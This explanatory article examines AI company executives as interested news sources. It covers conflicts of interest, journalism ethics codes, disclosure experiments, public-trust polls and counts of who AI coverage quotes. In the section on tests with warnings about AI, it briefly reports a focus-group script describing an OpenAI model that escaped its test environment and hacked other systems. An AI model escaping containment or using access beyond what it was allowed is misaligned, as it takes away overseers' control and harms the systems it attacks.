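# AI Company Executives as News Sources on the Risks of Their Own Products

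## What makes an AI executive an interested source

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies, known in the field as frontier AI developers, build the most capable AI models. Since 2023 their heads have often said in public that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Reporters reasonably quote these statements as expert opinion because the executives know the technology well, but the executives also sell it.

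An interested source is a person in the news who stands to gain or lose from how the public understands a matter, such as a landlord talking about rent control or a surgeon talking about the merits of surgery. The term is not an accusation. A surgeon who recommends an operation may be right and sincere but will still earn a fee. The fee creates a conflict of interest, which is a financial, professional or political stake that could bias what a source says. Readers can allow for the stake only if they know about it. A statement in the story that tells them about it is called a disclosure.

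### Why reporters go to executives anyway

Reporters turn to AI executives mostly because of their access. A developer trains and tests a model for months before releasing it, and hardly anyone outside the company can use it during that time. A computer science professor may understand the mathematics better than a chief executive does, but cannot tell a reporter what the unreleased model did last week.

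The speaker's position also makes a warning newsworthy. When the head of a large company says that its product might kill people, the remark is news whether or not it is true, and a reporter only has to confirm that the executive said it to print it accurately. Such stories are quick to write and hard to fault. Often the executive has already made the remark public by posting it online. In *Revising the Ethics Code* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), the journalism scholar Tom Rosenstiel described today's press as "less of a gatekeeper and more of an annotator" of what people have already heard. Annotation is most of what a reporter can add to an executive's warning.

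Reporters have difficulty putting an executive's claims about risk in context because few outsiders can check them. Testing a large model takes computing power, specialised staff and access that the developer controls. Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check because nobody can test them in advance. A reporter can still check what the model did in a published test, what the company has told investors, and whether its lobbyists supported or opposed the bill the executive mentioned. All this helps explain why studies of AI coverage find that it quotes industry sources so often.

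### The kinds of interest

An executive's most personal stake is in shares and pay. An executive who owns 2% of a company gains $200 million on paper for every $10 billion rise in its value. A warning about the product can raise that value if investors conclude that the product is more powerful than they had thought, or lower it if they expect lawsuits.

Fundraising is the company's interest more than the individual's, and it matters more at some times than others. A developer asking investors to pay for new data centres has to persuade them that its next model will far surpass the current one. Saying that the model could be dangerous rests on much the same claim about capability as saying that it will be worth a great deal. An interview in the week before a funding round closes therefore needs a different annotation from the same interview in a year with little fundraising.

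An executive's warning about a model can raise or lower sales, depending on the customer. A bank that hears that a model can break into computer networks may buy it to look for security flaws in its own network, while a school that hears the same warning may decide not to use it.

AI executives also have an interest in how governments regulate their companies. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate hearing that the government license powerful models. OpenAI itself would have needed a licence. This might have been a burden, but licensing can burden smaller competitors more. If a licence costs $10 million, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, while a start-up may have to give up. Critics who suspect companies of wanting rules for this reason speak of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.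 A company may instead want to avoid regulation, and talk about distant dangers in the hope that lawmakers will put off rules on nearer ones.

Reputation is the hardest interest to measure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have presented their company as the more careful of the two, so when its head warns about AI, he is also reminding recruits and customers why they might prefer Anthropic. An executive who has predicted danger for a decade has a personal reason to want the prediction taken seriously.

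Other sources on AI risk have interests too. An academic critic may hold a research grant from a rival developer, a campaigner needs worried donors, and a former employee may still own shares. A useful second source is therefore someone who lacks the executive's particular interest, even if they have others.

### Candor, hype and lobbying

A frame is the interpretation a story encourages through its headline, order, choice of sources and wording. Three frames recur in coverage of executives' warnings. In the candor frame, the warning is an honest admission by someone who knows the technology. In the hype frame, it is advertising, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In the lobbying frame, it is an attempt to shape or delay regulation.

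The head of Halden AI, an invented developer, might say, "The model we are training now could do terrible harm in the wrong hands, and governments aren't ready for it." Three reporters could write this up as follows.

- "AI chief admits fears about her own creation." The reporter mentions her fifteen years in the field, gives the quotation, and then turns to a colleague who describes her sleepless nights. This is the candor frame.
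- "Halden touts next model as too strong for the wrong hands." Here the second paragraph notes that the launch is six weeks away, and an analyst talks about demand. The reader comes away with the hype frame.
- "Halden chief presses Washington as licensing vote nears." The next voice belongs to a small competitor who could not afford the licence, and the frame is lobbying.

Every fact in all three stories could be true at once. The stories differ in which verb the reporter uses (admits, touts, presses), which fact the reporter puts beside the quotation, and who speaks next.

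None of the three frames settles whether the model is dangerous. The candor frame lends the claim the executive's authority but leaves out the executive's stake in it. The hype and lobbying frames include the stake, but a reporter can then mistake the motive for a refutation. An executive who truly believed the model was dangerous would also ask for rules and have a launch date. Evidence of an interest is therefore a reason to look for other evidence about the claim, but a weak reason to reject it.

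### What the journalism codes ask for

The best-known American code of journalism ethics, the Society of Professional Journalists' *Code* (2024, a web edition of a 2014 text), is voluntary. Under it, journalists should identify their sources clearly and give the public as much information as they can to judge a source's "reliability and motivations". They should also consider a source's motives before promising anonymity. This second rule matters when a company briefs reporters through an unnamed "person familiar with the model", because readers then cannot work out what stake the source has.

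The society's members have since approved the code's first revision in twelve years, with 93% in favour in early October 2026, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), which lists source transparency among the subjects of the revision. An Associated Press story on the draft, published by the Free Speech Center as *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026), quotes a line about "holding those with power accountable" that the drafters kept from 2014. The 2014 wording is the fair standard for nearly all the coverage of executives' warnings between 2023 and late 2026, because it was in force when reporters wrote.

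The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, gives advice that applies much more closely to AI executives. Many other newsrooms follow its stylebook, which added guidance on covering AI in August 2023. Meir summarised the guidance for the agency in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. Journalists should beware of far-fetched claims from developers, and should not quote company representatives on how powerful their technology is without some check on the claim. They should also aim to show how well the tools perform, whether any regulation covers them, and "who benefits and makes money". The drafters seem to have had boasts in mind when they wrote the advice about quotations, but a warning that a model could help to kill millions of people is also a claim about how powerful the model is, so the same advice should apply.

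Another pitfall Meir lists is dwelling entirely on the distant future at the expense of present concerns. An executive's forecast of catastrophe steers a reporter towards this mistake.

The Associated Press (AP) published its advice weeks after announcing a partnership with OpenAI, as Poynter, an American journalism institute, pointed out at the time. Such a tie doesn't undermine the advice, but it means a reporter may have to disclose the employer's interest as well as the executive's. AP expanded its AI chapter in May 2026, and *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) describes only additions to vocabulary, such as "AI agent" and "vibe coding".

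The BBC's editorial guidelines apply to its own output. The current edition took effect on 1 September 2025, and its impartiality section includes a part titled "Contributors' Affiliations and Supplied News Material". Under the 2019 edition, programme-makers should not assume that outside contributors such as academics and think-tank staff are unbiased, and should tell the audience about their affiliations, funding and particular viewpoints where these are relevant.

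BBC impartiality also does not require equal weight for all views. The BBC warns its staff against false equivalence and allows them to make judgements from evidence. A BBC reporter who investigates an executive's claim and finds little evidence for it may therefore say so. The reporter does not have to balance a well-supported warning by quoting whichever sceptic is available.

### An employer's name is not a disclosure of interest

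Almost every news story names a speaker's employer. Far fewer of the codes' demands are met by that than one might think, as four ways of introducing the same invented executive make plain:

- Ruth Maddern, an AI expert
- Ruth Maddern, chief executive of Halden AI
- Ruth Maddern, chief executive of Halden AI, which is training the kind of model that she warned about
- Ruth Maddern, whose company is seeking new investment and supports the licensing bill now before the Senate, and who owns 2% of its shares

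The first hides the connection. The second names the employer, which means little to a reader who has never heard of Halden AI. The third shows that she makes the product, but only the fourth shows what she stands to gain.

A chief executive's job title is usually enough to help readers judge her praise of her company's product, but not her warnings about it. If the head of a car company calls its cars safe, readers can see the motive and discount the remark. But when a chief executive warns about a product, readers who assume she wants to sell it will probably conclude that she is speaking against her own interest, and will trust her more. They would need to know about the funding round or the bill to see that the warning might also help her. The old SPJ wording about motivations and the AP advice about who makes money both call for that information, though neither specifies how much of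 it to fit into a 600-word story.

### Six questions for any story

Six questions can be used to compare stories. The answers have to come from the whole text, because reporters often leave a disclosure until near the end. The episodes that drew the most coverage between 2023 and 2026 are not a random sample of AI news. They can show how reporters have handled an executive's warning, but they don't reliably show how often reporters handle one well.

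1. Does the reporter identify the speaker as the maker of the product? A title is enough if the story also makes clear that the company builds the kind of system at issue.
2. Does the reporter state a financial interest? Shares, pay, fundraising and sales all count. A company's valuation counts for less when it appears only as a sign of the speaker's importance, with no link to the warning.
3. Does the reporter state a policy interest? "She called for regulation" reports a request. The interest is what the rule would do for her company or to it.
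4. Does the reporter quote someone without that interest, and how early? A critic in the third paragraph reaches many more readers than a critic in the thirtieth.
5. Does the reporter check the claim? Test results or documents are the best check, and an independent expert's opinion of the claim is a weaker one. A critic who talks only about the executive's motives has not checked it at all.
6. Which frame dominates? The headline and the opening paragraphs weigh most, since they colour everything after them. Some stories mix two frames so evenly that "mixed" is the only honest answer.

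## Why a warning about one's own product is persuasive

Sellers usually praise what they sell, so people listen more closely when a seller warns about it. A statement against interest is a claim that puts the speaker at a disadvantage. People believe such claims more readily because they can't see why anyone would make one falsely. American courts similarly assume that a reasonable person would hardly say something so damaging to themselves unless they believed it. Judges normally keep second-hand statements from a jury, but the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception when the original speaker can't testify and the statement exposed that speaker to a debt, a lawsuit or a prosecution.

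When a carmaker recalls a car, it pays for the repairs, may lose sales, and gives injured drivers evidence for lawsuits, so nobody suspects it of recalling a sound car for publicity. When the head of an AI developer says that AI might kill people, the warning sounds like a recall notice, even though the executive usually repairs nothing and the product usually stays on sale.

### A worked example

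Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It uses three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. The numbers in this example are illustrative and aren't estimates of anything about AI.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's product is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the company will warn the public with probability 0.8. If it is safe, a false warning would be costly, so the company will warn with probability 0.1. Now imagine 100 such companies. Twenty have a dangerous product, and 16 of those warn. Eighty have a safe product, and 8 of those warn. That makes 24 warnings, 16 of them true, so a listener who hears a warning should now put the danger at 16/24, or about 67%. As a formula:

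P(dangerous, given a warning) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

Next, suppose that a false warning would benefit the company, perhaps because investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Companies with a safe product now warn with probability 0.6, which adds 48 false warnings to the 16 true ones. The same warning should now raise the listener's belief by only 5 percentage points, to 16/64, or 25%, instead of by 47 points.

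A warning's effect on the listener's initial 20% estimate of danger depends only on how many times more likely a company with a dangerous product is to give it than a company with a safe one. That ratio is 8 to 1 in the costly case and 4 to 3 in the profitable one. Even if warnings were so expensive that companies with dangerous products gave them only a fifth of the time, a warning would still raise the estimate to 67%, as long as companies with safe products were an eighth as likely to give one. If both kinds of company warned equally often, the estimate should stay at 20%.

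A reader who thinks false warnings are equally likely to hurt or help the speaker would put the chance that the warning is true at about 36%. That is much too low if false warnings hurt the speaker and too high if they help. The reader therefore needs to know what the speaker stands to gain or lose by giving the warning.

The same arithmetic applies when several executives give the same warning. Two independent costly warnings would raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 94%, but two profitable ones would raise it only to 31%. If both executives are speaking because they want the same bill passed, their warnings aren't independent, and the second adds even less.

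### What a warning about AI costs and earns

Admitting that smoking was dangerous would probably have hurt cigarette makers' business. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts a December 1953 meeting at which tobacco executives decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more evidence. An admission from one of them would have been very valuable to the public. The article argues that AI executives have reversed this strategy by volunteering the dangers of their products. If doing so is good for business, their warnings deserve less credit than a cigarette maker's admission would have.

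A warning could plausibly benefit the company that issues it. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), called the doomsday talk "part fundraising", along with some self-justification, audience-seeking and ego. The same article notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, which is decent evidence that years of warnings hadn't frightened investors away, though not that the warnings attracted them. Axios also allows that the executives could simply be honest. The dispute over their sincerity came into the open with the 2023 extinction statement.

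One objection to the idea that false warnings are profitable is that most technology executives don't issue them. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that Big Tech chiefs typically predict that AI will change the world overwhelmingly for the better, with manageable risks. If talk of doom reliably raised money, they would probably engage in it more often. This is a good reason not to treat every warning as advertising, but the benefit of warnings probably differs between companies. A firm that already sells advertising or office software risks frightening its customers, while a younger developer depends more on investors' confidence in its next model.

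How much a warning harms the executive who gives it also depends on what it is about. Saying "Our current model helped a customer plan an attack" invites lawsuits and cancelled contracts, while saying "Some future system could escape human control" does not implicate any product the company sells now. Forecasts of catastrophe are mostly about future systems, so they probably harm their speakers less than they appear to.

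In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a more general version of the problem, in which someone estimating a quantity gets information from a better-informed person with different incentives. The listener can make more use of the information when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned, according to the summary in Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation on disclosure. An AI executive and the public both want to survive, but they may want different things from a licensing law. A reader could therefore reasonably trust an executive more on whether a danger exists than on which rule would reduce it.

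### Experiments on speakers who surprise their audience

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the power of the courts. The speaker was either a criminal or a prosecutor, and he argued for either tougher or more lenient treatment of criminals. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he asked for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he asked for tougher courts. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology textbook, cites the study as evidence that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

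Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined this reasoning more closely in 1978. They told readers about a speaker's background or audience before showing them his speech in favour of protecting the environment. Some readers were given information that made his position predictable. Others were given information that made it surprising, for instance that he was addressing business people. The surprised readers thought him less biased and moved further towards his view. Lumen Learning, an online textbook, also makes the converse point that listeners may discount a celebrity endorser or an expert witness because the person is being paid.

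Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two biases a listener may suspect in a speaker. A speaker with reporting bias knows the truth but has a reason not to tell it. Knowledge bias occurs when the speaker's background has given them a distorted picture of the truth. Disclosing an AI executive's shares mainly helps readers judge reporting bias. It does little to help them recognize knowledge bias in an executive who has spent ten years among colleagues who expect catastrophe. Such an executive may sincerely believe a false warning and give it even at great financial cost.

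Cain cites a 2005 study by Mercer, which suggests that managers who volunteer bad news about future earnings gain credibility, at least in the short term. These managers' position is much closer to an AI executive's than a criminal's is. But investors learn within months whether an earnings forecast was right, and nobody will be able to check a forecast of catastrophe that soon.

The experiments don't show that AI warnings are against the company's interest. A criminal clearly wants lenient courts, but people disagree about whether frightening talk helps or hurts an AI company. The experiments predict how readers will react if they believe it hurts the company, and presenting the warnings as candor encourages that belief.

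### What disclosure does to the adviser and the advised

Experiments give only moderate support to the idea that telling readers about a speaker's interest will help them judge it correctly, and one well-known study found that disclosure made things worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University guess the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Some students, the advisers, examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The rest, the estimators, read a suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and then guessed. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate in one condition, and when the estimators guessed too high in the other two. The researchers told the estimators about this conflict of interest in only one of those two conditions.

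| What paid the adviser | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Average guess | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when their conflict of interest was hidden, and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and may also feel free to mislead someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

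The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4. The average guess under disclosure was two cents from the true average, but individual guesses varied so much that the typical error grew. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round and advisers' rose from $1.50 to $1.86, though both changes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

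One flaw in the design, acknowledged in the dissertation, was that students tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the true value by accident. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which participants estimated more accurately, and paired each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. Advisers also had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advice averaged about $204,000 when interests matched, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate.

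A later paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found that disclosing a conflict of interest backfires when people don't discount the advice enough to offset how much worse disclosure makes it. Seeing the biased advice directly beside unbiased advice helped people. This is a reason for reporters to quote, close to the warning, someone who doesn't have the executive's financial interest, rather than rely on a sentence about the executive's shares.

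The finding about advisers applies only loosely to journalism. The reporter normally writes the disclosure, often after the interview, so the executive has less opportunity to exaggerate in response. An executive who begins "of course, I have a stake in this" is more like the adviser with the coin jar. Cain suggests that such openness can even increase trust, since the listener may take it as a sign of honesty or of deep involvement in the subject.

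The finding about the people advised probably applies better here, especially when an executive puts a number on the risk. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some suggestions came with a warning that their source was trying to push the answer up, or down. The students' answers shifted towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who sees an executive's estimate of "one in ten" may have the same trouble disregarding it, even with full disclosure.

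Doctors have shown more resistance. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of made-up trials of three made-up drugs to 503 specialists in internal medicine, 269 of whom took part. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that the summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a large drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health, or nobody as the funder. The doctors recognised the better methods and trusted them more. But at a given level of rigour, according to NEJM Clinician, they had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in government-funded trials.

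The Incidental Economist argues that the discount may have been rational, because a company can hide unfavourable data in ways that a reader of the summary can't detect. The same worry applies to AI developers and their unreleased models. But the doctors had a great advantage over newspaper readers. They were experts, and each summary gave them a method to judge as well as a motive, while a quotation about catastrophe may come with no method.

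The medical studies do not all agree either. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more encouraging laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI executive with a conflict of interest may not be lying at all. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect, and concluded that competition for clients can make compulsory disclosure unnecessary. AI executives also have reputations to protect, but that restrains their forecasts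 only if someone can eventually check them.

Despite the mixed evidence, regulators have sometimes insisted on disclosure in the press. Eleven of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron still recommended its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Cain reports that American regulators afterwards barred stock analysts from talking to newspapers that did not disclose the analysts' conflicts of interest. No such rule covers interviews with AI executives, so newsrooms have only their own codes to follow.

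### Tests with warnings about AI

Nobody appears to have tested the effect of disclosure in a news story about AI. No published randomised experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI from an executive and from someone without a stake. Existing studies address several related questions.

The closest evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to arguments for AI safety rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the grounds that these men run the companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the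 three names with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new script persuaded people much more.

This is limited evidence, because the firm didn't assign people to scripts at random and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an open admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. Even so, the result suggests that reporters are right to look for an incident or a test result to set beside an executive's opinion.

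In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, randomly attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from -100 to 100, bad news lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. Good news raised it by about 20 points from either. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of many outcomes, a preference about refrigerators. Neither messenger was selling AI, so the experiment doesn't show how a financial interest affects readers' responses.

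Other studies varied the message, or both the message and the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read texts by different writers, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Each writer wrote a different text, so a difference in reactions could come from the argument or from its author. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk moved them least and jobs and children moved them most, which suggests that an executive who only wanted to alarm the public would do better to talk about those topics than about extinction.

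A live audience can react differently. At a Harvard book talk on AI and existential risk, the audience's median estimate of the danger from unimpeded development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But these people had chosen to attend, were already worried, and heard a long argument followed by a two-sided conversation, while a newspaper reader gets perhaps two sentences from a chief executive.

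### How far the public trusts the people who run AI companies

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Most respondents said no for each leader. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% distrusted Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, 70% distrusted Musk and 69% distrusted Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. About three in four distrusted Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). The poll shows no sign that frequent warnings earn an executive general trust.

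The figures probably exaggerate the hostility to Amodei in particular. TechSpot puts trust in Altman at 31%, and the other 69% distrusted him, which leaves no room for "don't know". People who had never heard of Amodei may therefore have had to pick a side. Young adults are also unusually suspicious. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 79% of Americans under 30 didn't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, more than in any other age group. Among adults in general, Anthropic does well. It came 15th in the reputation ranking of 100 prominent companies that Axios (2026) published with the Harris Poll in May, while OpenAI came 68th (The Washington Times, 2026).

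Distrust of the industry's leaders isn't confined to the young. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters don't trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025 found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*. Publishing this embarrassing result was a small statement against Anthropic's interest, which makes the number easier to believe. In August 2026, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in a post quoted by Common Dreams (2026).

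Yet many members of the public share the executives' fears. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a September 2026 Politico poll found most Americans accept AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

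A person can consistently believe the warning and distrust whoever gives it. Someone who thinks Altman cares only about money, and that frightening talk loses money, has good reason to believe him when he sounds frightened. Someone else may have reached the same fear through films or reports of rogue models, without thinking about Altman. Pollsters can't distinguish these two people because they ask whether the leaders will act responsibly and whether AI is dangerous, but not whether the warnings are good for business.

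## How often AI executives are quoted

Most studies that count the people quoted or mentioned in a sample of AI news stories find that people from the technology industry rank first or nearly first. These studies, called source counts, have put the industry's share anywhere from 30% to 67% since 2018. They differ in both the newspapers they sampled and what they counted.

### British and Canadian coverage before ChatGPT

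Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, more than any other group.

That last figure, 33%, is a share of sources, although the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), describes it as a share of articles. The factsheet's summary refers to "a plurality of sources" from industry, and Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, later gave the number as 33% of the "unique sources". Academics made up 17% of sources, which fits the press release's own remark that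 industry had nearly twice as many as academia.

If "unique" means that the researchers counted each person once, the 33% understates how often readers saw the best-known executives quoted. Suppose three executives each appear in ten stories, and six other people appear in one story each. The executives are then 33% of the unique sources but account for 30 of the 36 appearances, or 83%.

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a later Reuters Institute paper by Brennen and his colleagues, examines which academics get into the news. They used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI specialists with academic email addresses in Britain and another 150 in the United States. Then they counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each one between September 1980 and September 2019. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic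 citations, so their scholarly standing does not explain the attention.

Using a statistical model that also accounted for factors such as gender and length of career, the researchers estimated that academics with industry ties received about 35 times as many mentions as other academics in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States. They warn that these estimates are very uncertain. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its size gives smaller ratios, about 8 in Britain and 11 in the United States.

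Industry ties may not have caused all of it, because technology companies hire academics who are already famous. One British journalist complained to the researchers that every academic in the field ended up at DeepMind. But companies also have large press offices, and another journalist reported getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Either way, a reporter who wants an independent view of an executive's warning can't assume that a professor will provide one, because the professor may work part-time for a developer.

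Reporters also return to the same few people. The ten most mentioned academics in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the 300 had none. The journalists the team interviewed said that a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quotation. Some admitted to copying quotations from other outlets' stories, which could separate an executive's remark from any disclosure the first reporter attached to it.

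*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) describes a similar pattern in Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, while the most cited critic of AI, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had 71 mentions. Dandurand and his co-authors argue that computer scientists also have a stake in AI, because they have spent their careers on it and often hold posts in bodies that promote it.

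### American and German newspapers after ChatGPT

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the coverage so much that older counts may no longer describe it. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Attention to AI rose tenfold. Journalists wrote more about its dangers, and experts and political leaders became more prominent. The researchers analysed sentences that mentioned AI but did not count who was speaking.

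In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) counted the people quoted and mentioned in a sample of *New York Times* stories from January to March 2024. People who worked in the commercial technology industry made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned. Only 6% of the people quoted came from civil society organisations, according to Barakat's full report, *Selective Perspectives*. The newspaper covered Elon Musk and Sam Altman more than anyone else.

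Barakat also found that the *Times* tended to call people from the industry "AI experts", while one story introduced a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". She argues that the word "outside" makes academics sound less expert. It may, but readers also learn from it that the professor doesn't work for the company in the story. The plain label "AI expert" is worse because it leaves out the person's industry job.

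In the German study *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined articles about text-generating AI in ten newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. They used software to find names, and a researcher then classified by hand everyone the articles quoted. Of 1,247 speakers, 30.1% came from businesses and 29.8% from science. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32 times, so each made up less than 3% of the total.

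Between July and September 2023, about half of those businesspeople appeared as users of AI or as people affected by it, rather than as sellers. Counting only AI developers would therefore make the industry's share even smaller.

The balance looks different for technical knowledge. Lüders and her co-authors judged that 730 of the speakers had some expertise on language models, the systems behind chatbots. About 41% of these experts knew how to build AI applications, and most of those worked for AI or software companies. Only about 20% were quoted as people who explain or study how the technology works, and nearly all of them were scientists. Another quarter offered ethical judgements. So German readers heard from plenty of scientists, but less often from one who could check a company's technical claims. The researchers call this part of their findings tentative because two people classifying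 the same speakers disagreed too often.

It is unclear why the *Times* and the German press differ so much. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American, so an American newspaper may cover them as domestic companies, while German reporters can reach a nearby university more easily than a company in the United States. The difference may also come from sampling, since Barakat included AI stories of every kind over three months, while the German team kept only speakers who had commented on language models.

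### Chief executives in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent counts come from CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring and communications advice. Its customers include the kind of people it counts, and it benefits if they decide their media image needs managing. That incentive is a reason to check its figures, though it doesn't clearly bias them in either direction.

For 2025, CARMA evaluated 12,000 articles from 500 major outlets in 37 markets. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that chief executives made up 43% of what it calls "top commentator groups". Marketing-Interactive puts academics at 26% and regulators at 20%.

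The 43% is probably chief executives' share of all appearances by the commentators CARMA classified. It is not their share of articles, because Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that they featured in "more than one in ten articles", a figure far below 43%.

CARMA also ranked individual AI leaders. Altman had 33% of their combined coverage in 2025, Musk 27% and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia 13%. Dario Amodei had 4%, despite years of public warnings.

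Amodei's share soon rose. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, repeated the analysis for CARMA with 6,006 articles from January to June 2026. Musk had a 30% share, Altman 28%, Amodei 17% and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about 3%. Sanchis attributes Amodei's rise to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI. If she is right, those clashes brought him more attention than his warnings had.

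Her summary says that chief executives accounted for almost half of all commentators, but her chart shows 30%, with another 25% for other senior executives. The apparent fall from 43% in 2025 may reflect a change in CARMA's categories. The 2025 figures for chief executives, academics and regulators add up to 89%, which leaves little room for a separate group of other executives as large as the one in 2026.

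In the 2026 report, Sanchis writes that Amodei has become a "credible, independent voice on AI governance and ethics". Amodei may be independent of the government, but he runs a company whose products the rules would cover.

### Different counts, different denominators

| Count | Coverage | Industry | Academics | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months | 33% | 17% | Unique sources |
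| Barakat | *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | 67% | Not separated | People quoted |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022–April 2024 | 30% | 30% | People quoted on language models |
| CARMA | 500 outlets, 2025 | 43% (chief executives only) | 26% | Leading groups of commentators |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets, January–June 2026 | 55% (all senior executives) | 14% | Leading groups of commentators |

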